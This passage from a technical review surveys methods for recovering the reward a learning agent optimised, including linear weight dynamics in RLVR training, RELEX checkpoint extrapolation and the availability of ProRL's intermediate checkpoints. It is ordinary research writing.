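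*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these papers, shows how much the results depend on the model of the learner. In its setting, an observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards. The first learner is "no-regret", which means that its average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks to zero. The observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one.

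Recovering the full reward is impossible in general. A learner that always picks the same action might do so because only that action earns a reward, or because all actions earn the same. Its behaviour is identical in both cases, so in at least one of them the observer's predictions will be wrong by a fixed amount per step on average.

Their second learner chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(estimated reward/temperature), and its estimates approach the true reward over time. It still picks worse actions sometimes, but less often the worse they are, so the observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by multiplying the log of each action's frequency by the known temperature. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but it divides by the probability of the rarest action. For complete responses from a language model, that probability would be so small that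 the bound would be useless (own inference).

| Work | What the observer has | What it assumes about the learner | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Two consecutive policies, or trajectories from each policy | Each update is an exact soft improvement | The reward up to shaping, if α is known |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Parameters, gradients and learning rates, or trajectories | Gradient steps; reward linear in known features | The weight of each feature |
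| Sivakumar and colleagues | Trajectories | REINFORCE steps at a small, known rate | A neural-network estimate of the reward |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | States and actions | No-regret, or softly choosing from estimates that converge | The best action for the first; the reward up to a constant for the second |

GRPO breaks the assumptions about updates. It takes a small clipped step at each update, whereas Jacq and colleagues require the exact improvement. It also rescales advantages and adds a penalty, so its updates don't follow the plain gradient of expected reward that the two gradient-based methods assume. AdamW then gives each weight a different effective step size. Replacing the assumed update rule with GRPO's own is possible, but would require the success rates and optimiser averages at each step.

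All four papers also assume a single underlying reward, which ProRL did not have. However, someone with a language model's weights can calculate the probability of any response, while the observers in these papers often have to estimate a policy from a few actions. The missing information for ProRL is mainly about the intermediate models and the updates between them.

### Estimating the missing checkpoints

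If training followed a predictable path, one might reconstruct the intermediate models without saving them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* that such paths are often close to straight. They fitted a line to each weight against the training step. They also had the original model write 64 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem and tracked the log-probability of every token in those solutions across checkpoints. Apart from a constant, this is the token's log-ratio relative to the original model.

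R² is the share of the variation that a straight line explains. Across 12 reinforcement learning setups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 for weights and between 0.73 and 0.84 for tokens. In a comparison run with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers, the medians were 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for tokens.

Those R² values do not rule out reversals. Suppose a token's log-probability rises steadily for three quarters of a run, then falls at the same rate and loses a third of its gain. A straight line fitted to that path has an R² of 0.82 (own arithmetic), about the same as the median token's in many of these runs. The paper also gives an example of a sentence whose log-probabilities fluctuated widely without following a straight line.

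Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise in the training signal. Individual updates vary a lot, but the variations cancel over many steps and leave a steady drift. When they added noise to supervised fine-tuning, the median R² for weights rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, although too much noise lowered it again. They also prove that, for small changes to the model, the expected GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction, that of the average gradient of the original model's successful responses.

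That theorem suggests that the path should bend when engineers change what counts as success, because this changes the set of successful responses (own inference). The paper also assumes a fixed mix of prompts. It only hypothesizes that each stage might follow its own line when training stages use different data. It also warns that the small-change assumption may fail in very long runs.

The runs in the study don't test resets, because the listed settings have no KL penalty and so no reference policy to replace. Wang and colleagues also found that the weights stopped following a straight line near entropy collapse. ProRL's engineers often reset the reference when training was going badly, so the straight-line approximation may be least accurate around the resets (own inference).

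Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, tested how well early checkpoints predict later ones. They trained three models with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, for 500 steps and saved a checkpoint at every step. For each weight matrix, their method, RELEX, finds the single pattern of change that best describes the early checkpoints. The size of that pattern grows almost linearly with training steps, so RELEX fits a line to it and extends the line to later steps. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

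| Model | Before training | Steps RELEX used | RELEX's prediction | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 75 | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 75 | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 100 | 87.4% | 88.5% |

The predictions become unreliable far beyond the observed steps. With 50 observed steps, the predicted 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.2% at step 400 but only 22.7% at step 1,000.

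RELEX's predicted model had similar accuracy to the real one, but its weights were different. Wei and colleagues compared the predicted and real weight changes of the 1.5-billion-parameter model using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500, when the predicted change was also 2.7 times as large as the real one.

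Multiplying 2.7 by 0.35 gives about 0.95, so the predicted weights moved roughly the right distance in the real run's direction and much further in unrelated directions (own arithmetic, rough because both figures are averages over weight matrices). That could explain why the predicted checkpoint solved problems about as well as the real one. But the unrelated changes could still alter the probabilities of particular responses, so log-ratios from a predicted checkpoint may be wrong even when its accuracy is right (own inference).

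Someone with only the first and last models of a ProRL run would need to estimate the models in between. The simplest way is to assume that log-probabilities change linearly with training steps. A segment with n_k of the run's N steps then accounts for n_k/N of the difference in total log-ratio between any two responses to the same prompt. For segments of 600, 200 and 600 steps, the fractions are 43%, 14% and 43%, whatever the responses contain (own arithmetic).

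A fixed split of this kind cannot show a reversal, because every segment changes each preference in the same direction as the total. For the habit that training added and then removed, the actual changes were +2 and −2, but the line gives 0 for both segments. If the second change were −1.5, the line would give 0.25 for each of two equal segments. With equal segments, the line in log-probabilities is also the history derived earlier for a constant reward, a constant β and exact segments. An investigator who draws this line to check whether training was steady has therefore already assumed that it was.

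Interpolating between the original and final weights doesn't solve this. A network's outputs can change nonlinearly along a straight path in its weights, so a habit might appear to rise and fall because of that nonlinearity rather than the order of training (own inference). RELEX's data also suggest that the early part of a run can differ from the overall direction. The main direction of change that Wei and colleagues found using all 500 checkpoints had a cosine of only 0.50 with the actual change at step 100.

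A large mismatch between an early checkpoint's extended direction and the final model does not by itself show that the reward changed. The cosine of 0.35 came from a run with no reported resets or reward changes.

### Which checkpoints are available

Wang and colleagues report using intermediate reinforcement learning checkpoints from three open projects: DeepScaleR, which started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as ProRL; JustRL, which started from an NVIDIA model of the same size; and Skywork-OR1-7B. They list all three among existing resources they used under public release terms. However, they also count about 2,000 GPU hours of their own for every run in the study, so it is unclear how many checkpoints came from the projects and how many came from repeating the projects' recipes.

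Such checkpoints could show how often preferences reverse during training. They would be less useful for testing the conversion from log-ratios to rewards, which requires a KL penalty.

NVIDIA may have published ProRL's intermediate checkpoints, but this is unconfirmed. The most informative ones would be those from the three known hard resets and from just before and after the engineers introduced the termination penalty. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle to publishing them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up about 3 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the seven models between ProRL's eight runs would need about 21 GB (own arithmetic).
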